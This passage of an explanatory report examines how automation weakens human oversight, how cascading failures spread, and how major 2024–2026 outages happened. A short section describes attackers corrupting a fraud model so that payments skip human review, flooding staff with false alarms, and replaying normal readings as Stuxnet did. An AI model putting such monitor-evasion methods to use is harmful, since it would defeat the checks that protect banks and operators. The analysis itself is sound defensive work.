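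Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, therefore treat ordinary outages and a provider's complete failure separately. They first calculate what an outage costs one customer. If a day without service costs a, the outage lasts T days and recovery takes another V days, the loss without a fallback is aT + aV/2, because losses shrink steadily during recovery. If a fallback starts after U days and leaves a share b of the daily loss, the total is a[U + b(T − U)] + abV/2. A company that loses €100,000 a day would lose €150,000 from a one-day outage and a one-day recovery. A fallback that starts after six hours and prevents 80% of the remaining loss would reduce this to €50,000.

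The insurer next chooses how much of its insured business should rely on each provider. Lopez and Nkameni minimise ½w′Σw + λm′w, where w lists the insured turnover that depends on each provider. The first term measures how much ordinary losses vary and move together, as recorded in Σ. The second adds up the damage if each provider failed for all its customers, with m giving the damage per unit of turnover. The more the insurer fears such a failure, the higher it sets λ. Without the second term, an insurer that charges in proportion to expected losses may favour customers of less reliable providers, because they pay higher premiums. The method does not need the probability of a complete failure, which Lopez and Nkameni consider impossible to estimate accurately.

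The November email outage was a moderate test. The investment firm Euler ILS expected it to cost insurers between $100 million and $1 billion, according to *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026). That is at most about 7% of the nearly $15 billion that customers worldwide paid for cyber insurance in 2025, and well below the level at which investors in catastrophe bonds, who cover part of an insurer's largest losses in return for interest, would have to pay. Insured losses can understate the full damage, though, because many policies pay nothing for the first eight or 12 hours and some exclude technical failures that do not involve an attack, according to Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims*.

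Longer outages could cost far more. Asensio and colleagues cite estimates of $4 billion to $53 billion for a cloud outage lasting half a day to three days. The reinsurer Swiss Re concluded in September 2026 that when many cyber losses occur at once, the total in extreme cases exceeds what private companies can absorb (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). Customers or governments would have to bear the rest.

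American cyber insurance prices have fallen for eight quarters in a row, even though claims rose 20% in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Lower prices are weak evidence that shared platforms are safe. An insurer that covered only the ten organisations on the shared platform would pay no claims in 99 years out of 100, and could look very profitable until the year it had to pay all ten.

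## The case that human checking is the weakest part

Companies that automate a decision usually promise that a person will watch the system and step in if it goes wrong. Some researchers think this promise is the least reliable part of the arrangement. They argue that people who watch a machine that is nearly always right stop looking closely and slowly lose the skill to do its work themselves, while everyone else relaxes because somebody is watching. In their view, even a capable and conscientious employee would fail, because nobody could do the job as managers have designed it.

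### Why watching a machine is harder than it looks

The argument predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in which automatic controls did the routine work. Bainbridge wrote that engineers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operators' job becomes mostly watching the controls and taking over when the controls fail.

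Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots the target and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Before automation, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn the same skills.

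Watching is also difficult because it requires sustained attention. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

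Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the computer is doing. A company installs the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If they look wrong, the error could be in the computer's decision or in the operator's judgment. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", but that is true of only some checks. For example, a bank analyst who is worse than the model at spotting fraud can still phone the customer and get information the model doesn't have.

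Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. An operator who takes over once a week gets about 50 chances to practice a year, while one whose system fails every ten years may get three in a career. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on a software practitioner's blog, applies her argument to office work that AI agents do while a person watches.

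### Trusting a machine too much or too little

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which includes failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering how the change will affect the people who work with the automation.

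*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, the paper describes paper-mill workers who rejected automated controllers. Neither case involved AI.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they can far outnumber real ones even when an alarm system looks accurate. Suppose a security system screens a million log-ins a day, ten of them by intruders. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate log-ins, it raises about 10,000 alarms, of which nine are real. An employee who ignored every alarm would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss every intruder. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often overlook how rare the danger is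 when they set an alarm's sensitivity.

The idea of abuse matters because it shifts attention from the employee to the people who designed the job. A manager who gives an analyst 72 seconds to check each suspicious payment makes both misuse and disuse more likely.

### Rules that require a human

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) extends the argument to law by examining 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

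Green finds problems with each approach. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Letting officials disagree with the computer helps only if they can tell which recommendations are wrong, and he reads most of the research as showing that they can't reliably. None of the policies defines "meaningful" precisely. He also thinks time pressure makes checking harder. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

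Green concludes that such rules do harm as well as failing to help, because they make a poor algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew that the scores could be wrong, but relied on judges to use their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may not change any sentence, and that if it may, the judge needs some way to recognise a bad score.

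In the Wisconsin case, a court accepted a doubtful tool because a person would oversee it. One case does not establish how often this happens, and a survey of policy documents cannot show which algorithms agencies would have rejected without the promise of oversight. Green also acknowledges contrary evidence that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a screening algorithm. He leaves open how much human oversight could improve with better design, but doubts that better design could remove the problem.

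Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show by testing that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before starting. Where a decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has proved reliable, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. His criticism of oversight also applies to companies, but his public approval requirement would be harder to apply to American infrastructure, because private companies own and run most of it.

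### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, suggests one reason why organisations keep relying on human checking even if it often fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

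Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. The flight computers ran conventional software, not AI.

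The pilots made serious mistakes, and Elish does not deny it. She objects that news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and gave much less attention to the manufacturer, Airbus, which knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

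AI contributed to the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car misclassified her and hit her. The car was a modified Volvo whose built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The day after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Police later suspected that the driver had been watching a television programme, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

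Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a fault in its conventional software, and patients and their families sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the public heard about those accidents only after months of investigation, whereas reporters covering a sudden crash look for a cause immediately. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

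### What an attacker gains

These weaknesses matter more when someone is trying to exploit them. A thief who needs a bank employee to release payments has to deceive or bribe that employee for each payment. But if the thief corrupts the bank's fraud model so that it gives low scores to payments going to the thief's accounts, those payments never reach an analyst, because the bank has already set its software to act on the model's scores.

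An attacker can also make the remaining checks less useful. By triggering thousands of false alarms, an attacker may lead staff to ignore an alarm or switch it off. Bainbridge noticed that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to manage, and an attacker can hide damage on purpose. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did not use AI, but it replayed normal readings to operators while it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. An attacker can also wait until the busiest day of the year to disable the automation, when staff are least able to take over.

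Blaming the operator may leave the system open to another attack. If a bank concludes that an analyst carelessly approved a fraudulent payment, it may retrain the analyst and keep using the corrupted model.

Even so, a weak human check can be worth having against an attacker who needs to get past it many times. If an analyst has a one-in-ten chance of catching each fraudulent payment, independently of the others, a thief who needs 20 payments to go through has only a 12% chance of avoiding detection. The check helps only if the payments reach the analyst, and it offers much less protection against an attacker who needs a single approval, such as permission to shut down a power station.

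### Keep people practised and in charge

People who accept all of this draw different conclusions from it, and Bainbridge's paper contains early versions of at least three. One is to give operators the practice that automation has taken away. The best argument for this is that engineers can automate responses only to problems they have foreseen, so someone has to be able to deal with the rest. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators if that was impractical. *Automation and Human Factors*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), similarly advises designers to avoid automating so much that users become bored.

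Practice on the live system adds errors. If operators spend half an hour of each eight-hour shift in manual control and make errors at twice the machine's rate, total errors rise by about 6%. Simulators avoid this problem, but trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. They can teach general problem-solving strategies, but these may not be enough.

The main objection is that practice does not solve the problem of volume. Five analysts cannot check two million payments a day, however skilled they are. Training is also easy for managers to cut, because a company pays for it every year but sees the benefit only in a rare emergency.

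### Slow the automation to human speed

Others would change the machine to suit the person. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. This keeps responsibility and control together, because the person who answers for a decision has had time to understand it. Working at this slower rate also limits the damage from a corrupted system, because someone may discover the attack before the system has acted thousands of times.

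A bank could slow only the decisions that would be hardest to reverse, for example by sending the largest 1% of its two million daily payments to analysts. At 72 seconds per payment, it would need 50 analysts, and 72 seconds may already be too short for a proper check.

The more serious objection is that attackers and physical processes will not slow down to give people time to check. Bainbridge herself thought manual shutdown was suitable only when a plant could safely wait several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

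### Replace human review with independent machine checks

The remaining option is to have another machine do the checking. A program does not get bored, and it can examine every decision instead of one in a thousand. It can also be much simpler than the system it checks. For example, a bank could cap the total that its software may send to any new account in a day. The cap would not need to identify fraud, so it would limit a thief's gains even if the fraud model had approved every payment. The Uber crash also supports this approach, because commentators thought, based on investigators' findings, that the Volvo's own braking system would have stopped the car in time.

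The main objection is that the two machines may not fail independently. Suppose a fraud model misses one fraudulent payment in 100, and a checking program misses one in 100 of the fraudulent payments it examines. If their mistakes are unrelated, one fraudulent payment in 10,000 gets past both. But if one in ten of the model's misses has a cause that makes the checking program fail too, about one in 900 gets through. An attacker who steals an administrator's password may also be able to alter both programs at once. And when the two disagree about a case that no rule covers, a person still has to decide which is right, probably with little practice.

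## How a local fault becomes a system-wide failure

Servers in large data centres crash every day, and users seldom notice because other servers take over the work. Occasionally, shifting the work spreads the failure to those other servers. Two well-known models, neither specific to AI, explain how a small fault can grow. One describes work moving from failed parts to healthy ones, and the other describes two networks that cannot run without each other.

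### When healthy parts inherit the work

In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), the physicists Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai modelled a network in which each point, such as a router or an electricity substation, has a load equal to the number of shortest routes between other points that pass through it. Each point can carry its normal load plus a fixed margin. When one point fails, its traffic moves to the new shortest routes. Any point that now carries more than its capacity also fails, and traffic shifts again until no remaining point is overloaded.

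In simulations, random failures seldom spread far, even in networks where a few points carried most of the traffic, because they usually hit points that carried little. But disabling the single busiest point could bring down much of one of these networks. Networks with evenly spread traffic were less vulnerable. These results give some support to concerns about concentration in a few cloud companies, although in the simulations traffic always takes the shortest route and nobody intervenes.

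A simpler version, in which the surviving parts share the work equally, is closer to how a group of servers behaves. Suppose 100 servers each carry a load of 1.0 and can carry up to 1.25:

| Situation | Total traffic | Working servers | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 14 servers lost | 100 | 86 | 1.16 |
| 10% more traffic | 110 | 100 | 1.10 |
| Both at once | 110 | 86 | 1.28 |
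| Ten more servers fail | 110 | 76 | 1.45 |
| 80 servers gone in total | 110 | 20 | 5.50 |

The group of servers can handle either problem alone, but the two together push each server past 1.25, and every further failure makes the next one more likely. An operator who tested each problem separately would have correctly concluded that the servers could handle it.

Restarting a failed system is harder than keeping it running. At least 88 of the 100 servers must be running to carry 110 units of traffic. If all 100 have failed and engineers restart ten while all the traffic is waiting, each of the ten receives 11 units and fails again. The engineers have to hold back some traffic or restart at least 88 servers at once.

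### When two networks need each other

Sergey Buldyrev, Shlomo Havlin and colleagues published the second model in *Nature* as *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). In this model, points fail because they lose connections, not because they are overloaded. Each point in one network and its partner in the other depend on each other, as a power station might depend on a router that needs the station's electricity. A point keeps working only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected part of its own network.

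Suppose some power stations fail. The routers that depend on them stop, which cuts other routers off from the main communication network. The power stations that depend on those routers stop too, and this may cut off more power stations. Failures continue to spread between the two networks until no more follow or nothing is left working.

For two large networks with randomly placed links, the outcome follows from one equation:

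P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

Here p is the share of points that survive the initial damage, k is the average number of links each point has within its own network, and P is the share still working at the end. The expression 1 − exp(−kP) is the chance that a point has at least one link to the part of its network that still works at the end. The equation squares this chance because the point and its partner both need such a link.

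If x = kP, the equation becomes pk = x/(1 − exp(−x))². The right-hand side has a minimum of about 2.455, at x of about 1.256. If pk is below that minimum, the only solution is P = 0, which means total collapse, so the threshold for p is about 2.455/k. For a single network, the denominator is not squared, and the right-hand side approaches 1 as x approaches zero. The threshold is therefore 1/k, and P falls gradually to zero as p approaches it.

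With four links per point, the difference looks like this:

| Points lost at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39% of its points, while a single network lasts until it has lost 75%. The suddenness of the collapse may matter more to an operator than the lower threshold, because almost a third of the points are still working just before it happens. A network can therefore still be serving many of its customers when one more small fault would cause total failure.

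In the model, a few highly connected hubs make interdependent networks more vulnerable to random damage, because a hub may depend on a partner in another network that has few links. In a single network, such hubs are known to make random damage easier to survive.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Each point fails as soon as its one partner does, with no battery or second supplier to keep it running. In a follow-up paper the same year, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed that if few enough points depend on the other network, the decline is gradual instead of sudden.

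Buldyrev's team used the September 2003 blackout in Italy as its motivating example. It argued that failing power stations disabled communications, and that the loss of communications disabled more power stations. The European grid operators' own inquiry gave an explanation that relied less on interdependence and was much closer to Motter and Lai's model. It found that a Swiss power line failed after a flashover to a tree, its load moved to a second line, and operators did not relieve that line quickly enough.

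### Links that absorb a failure

Connections can also help contain a cascade. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2012), Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht simulated load as grains of sand that pile up at each point of a network. When a pile gets too high, it topples onto its neighbours, which may topple in turn. Adding a few links between two such networks made the largest cascades in each less likely, because one network could pass some of its load to the other. Adding too many had the opposite effect, partly because large cascades could then spread in from the other network. In one example, large cascades were least likely when roughly 7 or 8 percent of points had a link to the other network.

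Adding a second group of 100 servers to the example shows why both effects occur. Each server again has a capacity of 1.25, and the second group carries normal traffic while the first carries 10% more than normal. By itself, the first group can lose only 12 servers. If the two groups share all their work, they carry 210 units and need 168 servers, so the first group can lose 32 before anything else fails. But if it loses 33, both groups go down, whereas without the link the second group would have kept running.

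Brummitt and colleagues noted that each owner may prefer a different number of links. In the example, the first group's owner gains protection and the second group's owner takes on a risk, at least until their positions reverse.

It is also uncertain how well any of these models describes real equipment. Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack (2010) examined this for electricity grids in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* They simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern United States grid and in a standard test network, and compared measures based only on the pattern of connections with blackout sizes from a model that included power flow. Deliberate attacks were worse than random failures under both approaches, but the results for individual simulations correlated only mildly. They concluded that judging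 a grid by its connections alone can be misleading.

A local fault in a power grid can spread partly because electricity divides among all the available lines according to physical laws, so a failure can overload a line far away. In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues modeled a power grid together with the communication network that helps control it. In all but the most extreme version of the model, tighter coupling between the two made the grid less vulnerable, because the communication network let operators respond as failures spread.

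This is good evidence against applying Buldyrev's 39% threshold to a real power grid. It matters less for cloud services, where software distributes requests among healthy servers according to rules that engineers choose. The simple model of load redistribution describes those rules fairly well.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Requests to Microsoft 365 pass through network gateways, servers between users and services such as email. Microsoft has two gateway systems of different designs so that many services can switch to the other if one has trouble. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces at length a post in which Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained this.

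In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix on the servers of its primary gateway. Under heavy load, a defect in the fix stalled work by making many tasks wait for the same resource. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker ones. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble.

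At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automated system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the primary gateway, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). That gateway also serves Exchange Online, the email system, and nearly 14% of its capacity was already out of service. Lamanna first attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, but in its final report on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributed it to planned maintenance. The correction is important because a company can postpone maintenance, unlike an unexpected fault, when traffic is unusually heavy.

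A few servers failed in the following hours, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. The main outage began at 16:20 UTC, as North American traffic approached its peak. When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's software sent its users to the remaining servers, which made the same defect more likely to occur there. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna calling it "a cascading failure from server to server". Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. El Cronista's summary of the final report applies that figure to North America, while Lamanna's post gives no region.

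The invented servers failed in the same way, except that Microsoft's failure also required a defect. According to Microsoft's report, the combination of missing capacity, extra Teams traffic and the daily peak was within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect. In terms of the example, Microsoft's engineers might have believed that each server could carry 1.5, when the defect had reduced its real capacity to 1.25. A load of 1.28 would then have looked safe.

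Every server in the gateway also had the same defect, which is the monoculture problem within a single company. Each server that took over had that defect and a heavier load.

Microsoft divides the gateway into regions and thousands of smaller units to keep a fault in one from spreading to the rest. This containment failed because of what Lamanna called "a separate issue" but did not describe. The second gateway gave better protection. Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps could switch to it and recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which could not. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. This is some evidence for the value of diversity, although the same kind of switch had put Teams traffic on the primary gateway in the first place.

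Microsoft's engineers took until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, to establish that servers were overloaded because so many others were missing, not because traffic had surged. The two problems look the same from a single machine. In the invented group, 110 units on 86 servers and 128 units on 100 servers both come to about 1.28 units per server. In this tightly coupled system, the cascade had done most of its damage by the time Microsoft knew the cause.

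Microsoft first stopped installing new software, moved traffic elsewhere and restarted servers, as CNA's *Microsoft 365, Outlook down for thousands of US users, Downdetector shows* reported that day. These steps were sensible but could not fix the defect, because the restarted servers still had the faulty code and waiting traffic overwhelmed them at once. The usual tools for undoing a change did not help quickly because the change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that returned the code to its earlier state. They took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and put it back into service. They worked in large blocks, sometimes more than half a region at a time.

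By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, the repair had reached part of the gateway. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the active disruption ended at 16:10 UTC, nearly 24 hours after it began. Microsoft found that no business emails were permanently lost, partly because it had extended its retry period for undelivered messages from 24 to 48 hours.

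The outage delayed email and also affected hospital care. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations, that staff went back to paper records in places, and that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. Using paper kept part of the service going. The same article cites the Anderson Economic Group's estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

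The Microsoft outage also affected AI services. OpenAI warned that new links between its products and Microsoft's might fail, and Anthropic blamed "an upstream provider" for trouble with its Microsoft 365 connector (Varghese, Mehraj and Kalia, 2026, *Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands*). Anthropic's connector returned errors for many requests to read mail, check a calendar or search. These connector failures would not by themselves have stopped anyone from using the models for other work. But an organisation whose AI agent sorts incoming complaints through such a connector would have lost that service, even with no fault in the agent.

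Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes, though AI's role in the November outages is still disputed. Microsoft's early explanations should be treated with some caution because its account changed. On the first day it blamed an earlier capacity upgrade and a recent network change, but its later accounts focused on a July software fix.

People who think large failures are inevitable can point out that every condition except the defect was normal, and that a routine safety measure helped set off the collapse. Their opponents can reply that a load test on newer machines might have found the defect in July. Both are probably right about this case, but it is harder for the opponents to show how testers would know which test to run. If 20 operating conditions can each be present or absent, there are 1,140 possible groups of three, and a tester who does not know which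 three matter may have to try them all.

### The air traffic ground stop of 13 November

The following afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped most flights in the country. Newsday's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) describes it as the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years.

The trouble began in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper telephone connection with optical fibre. A technician tried to install a new router on 21 October and gave up, then had difficulty again when he returned on 13 November. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress. The fibre line had a fault the technician did not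 know about, so the router could not configure itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", in Bedford's words, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.

The network was soon receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk, and older equipment became unstable. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights had intermittent problems with radar and radio on both their primary and backup lines. Some frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, but the FAA could not rely on them.

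The network recovered after L3Harris blocked the site in El Dorado and another in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA also switched off a broadcasting function on the routers where the flood began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. The problem had started at about 3:30 pm Eastern time, and flights resumed at 8:15 pm. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations.

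L3Harris gives a somewhat different explanation, saying that two types of router were incompatible and that the change from copper to fibre made this worse. Each side has a reason to prefer its own version, since a bad installation reflects on the contractor, while incompatible equipment spreads the blame to the router's manufacturer and whoever approved the design. The Amarillo router, installed about three weeks earlier, also malfunctioned, which is hard to explain by one technician's mistake in Arkansas. Both accounts may be partly true. Neither involves AI, and officials found no sign of a cyberattack.

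The flood in the FAA's network differed from the Microsoft cascade because the fault created new work, whereas in the load model healthy parts only take over the work of failed ones. If each message prompts 0.9 further messages on average, a single message leads to ten in all. If each prompts 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the 50th round alone adds about 117 messages for every original one. Adding capacity to such a network only delays the overload, so engineers have to cut off the source, as L3Harris did.

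After the radar faults, the last step was a human decision by the FAA to stop traffic, because its controllers could not be sure of seeing and speaking to every plane. This turned a possible safety failure into an expensive delay. An operator can make that choice only if the service can be delayed.

### CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a configuration file that made this software look for a 21st value in a list of 20. The software read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had failed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, because a computer that crashes whenever it starts may not stay on long enough to download a fix.

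The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure, because all the affected computers received the same bad file. CrowdStrike's product also uses machine learning, but the company's own analysis traced the fault to conventional code and a check that failed to catch a mismatch.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 20 October 2025 combined a fault in automated software with other services' dependence on one database. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, several copies of one program keep the internet addresses of a database service called DynamoDB up to date. One copy was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, leaving the database with no address. Amazon's other services could not find the database and began to fail, according to the company's published summary.

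Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but full recovery took roughly 12 hours more. The system that starts new virtual servers had such a large backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them, so engineers had to limit incoming requests. The programs that caused the trouble made changes without human approval, but they were ordinary automation, not AI. Perplexity, an AI search service, was among the AWS customers that went down.

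On 18 November 2025, a faulty file used by an AI model caused an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The company uses the machine-learning model to judge whether each visitor is a person or a bot. Every few minutes, it refreshes a file listing the features, or clues, that the model considers. A change to database permissions made many entries in this file appear twice, which pushed it past a limit of 200 features and crashed the software that read it on machines around the world. Users could not reach services including ChatGPT and the social network X. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack.

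AI contributed to the failure because the bot detector needed a constantly updated file, which Cloudflare distributed quickly to its whole network. The failure did not come from an error in the model's output, and a conventional spam filter with the same arrangement could have failed in the same way.

Some customers were on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Any website that automatically blocked visitors with low scores would have turned away real people, and its operators may have been slower to notice than those whose sites went down. This is the only one of the five failures in which an automated decision system is known to have kept running while producing wrong results.

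### Which model fits which failure

| Failure | How it spread | Closest model | AI's part in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One bad file reached millions of computers | Common-mode failure | None |
| AWS, 2025 | Services could not find a database, then a backlog slowed recovery | One-way dependence, followed by overload | None |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | One oversized file reached machines worldwide | Common-mode failure | The file fed a machine-learning bot detector |
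| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Rerouted traffic overloaded servers with the same defect | Load redistribution | None, according to Microsoft |
| Air traffic, 2026 | A fault generated a flood of messages | Multiplying load | None in the accounts of the FAA and L3Harris |

Of the five, only the Microsoft outage fits Motter and Lai's idea well. None fits Buldyrev's, probably because providers seldom depend on their customers. When Anthropic's connector lost access to Microsoft's email, the loss did not disable more of Microsoft's servers. Damage that spreads in one direction can still be enormous, but it stops when it reaches organisations that nobody else relies on.

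The evidence from five famous outages should lower confidence in claims that AI infrastructure is already close to the sudden collapse in Buldyrev's model. It does not refute the model, because the sample is small and unrepresentative, and none of the outages tested the link between AI and the power grid.

### What would show how common these cascades are

Famous outages do not show how often local faults spread, because faults that stay local get little publicity. Lamanna said that rerouting users away from failed servers "happens often" and normally makes the service more reliable. A useful count would therefore include every time a provider rerouted traffic and the number of further failures that followed.

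If a provider had rerouted traffic 200 times without a cascade, and the occasions were independent and similar, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.5% each time, at the 95% confidence level. At 100 reroutings a year, a 1.5% risk would mean one or two cascades a year on average.

Researchers would most like to know how many further failures each failure causes on average. If this number, r, is below 1, one initial fault leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) failures in total. That means two failures when r is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small error in estimating r can therefore make a fragile system look fairly safe. The electrical engineer Ian Dobson has estimated similar figures for power grids from utilities' records of which lines failed and when. Cloud and AI companies presumably have comparable records but do not publish them.

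Exact times would also help to distinguish cascades from common-mode failures. If computers crash soon after receiving a file, however busy they are, the file is the likely cause. If they crash one after another as their load rises, each failure is probably helping to cause the next. An investigator therefore needs to know when each group of servers failed, and its load and capacity throughout the incident.

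A record of who depends on whom is still missing. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European financial firms to report major technology incidents to their regulators and keep a register of their technology suppliers. Together, the reports and registers could show how often one supplier's failure affects several firms at once. But firms do not have to report minor incidents, so regulators still learn little about how often a fault begins to spread and then stops.

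## Whether AI systems make the same mistakes at the same time

The registers that European financial firms keep can show that forty banks rent the same model. They show much less about whether banks that use different models will make the same mistakes, and models from different developers may still miss the same fraud. The more often that happens, the less a bank gains by adding a second model, and the less an industry gains by using several.

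If two checkers each miss 10% of attacks, either one alone lets through 100 out of 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second misses 10% of the attacks the first misses, so 10 get past both. If the second instead misses 60% of those attacks, 60 get past both. Testing each checker alone would not distinguish the two cases, since each would still catch 90%.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

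Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. To make critical software more reliable, a company can have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority answer. The theory assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

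Six of the programs made no mistakes in a million tests, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had misunderstood the same geometry. For example, three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities failed together.

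Advocates of the method criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but it did not call the method useless.

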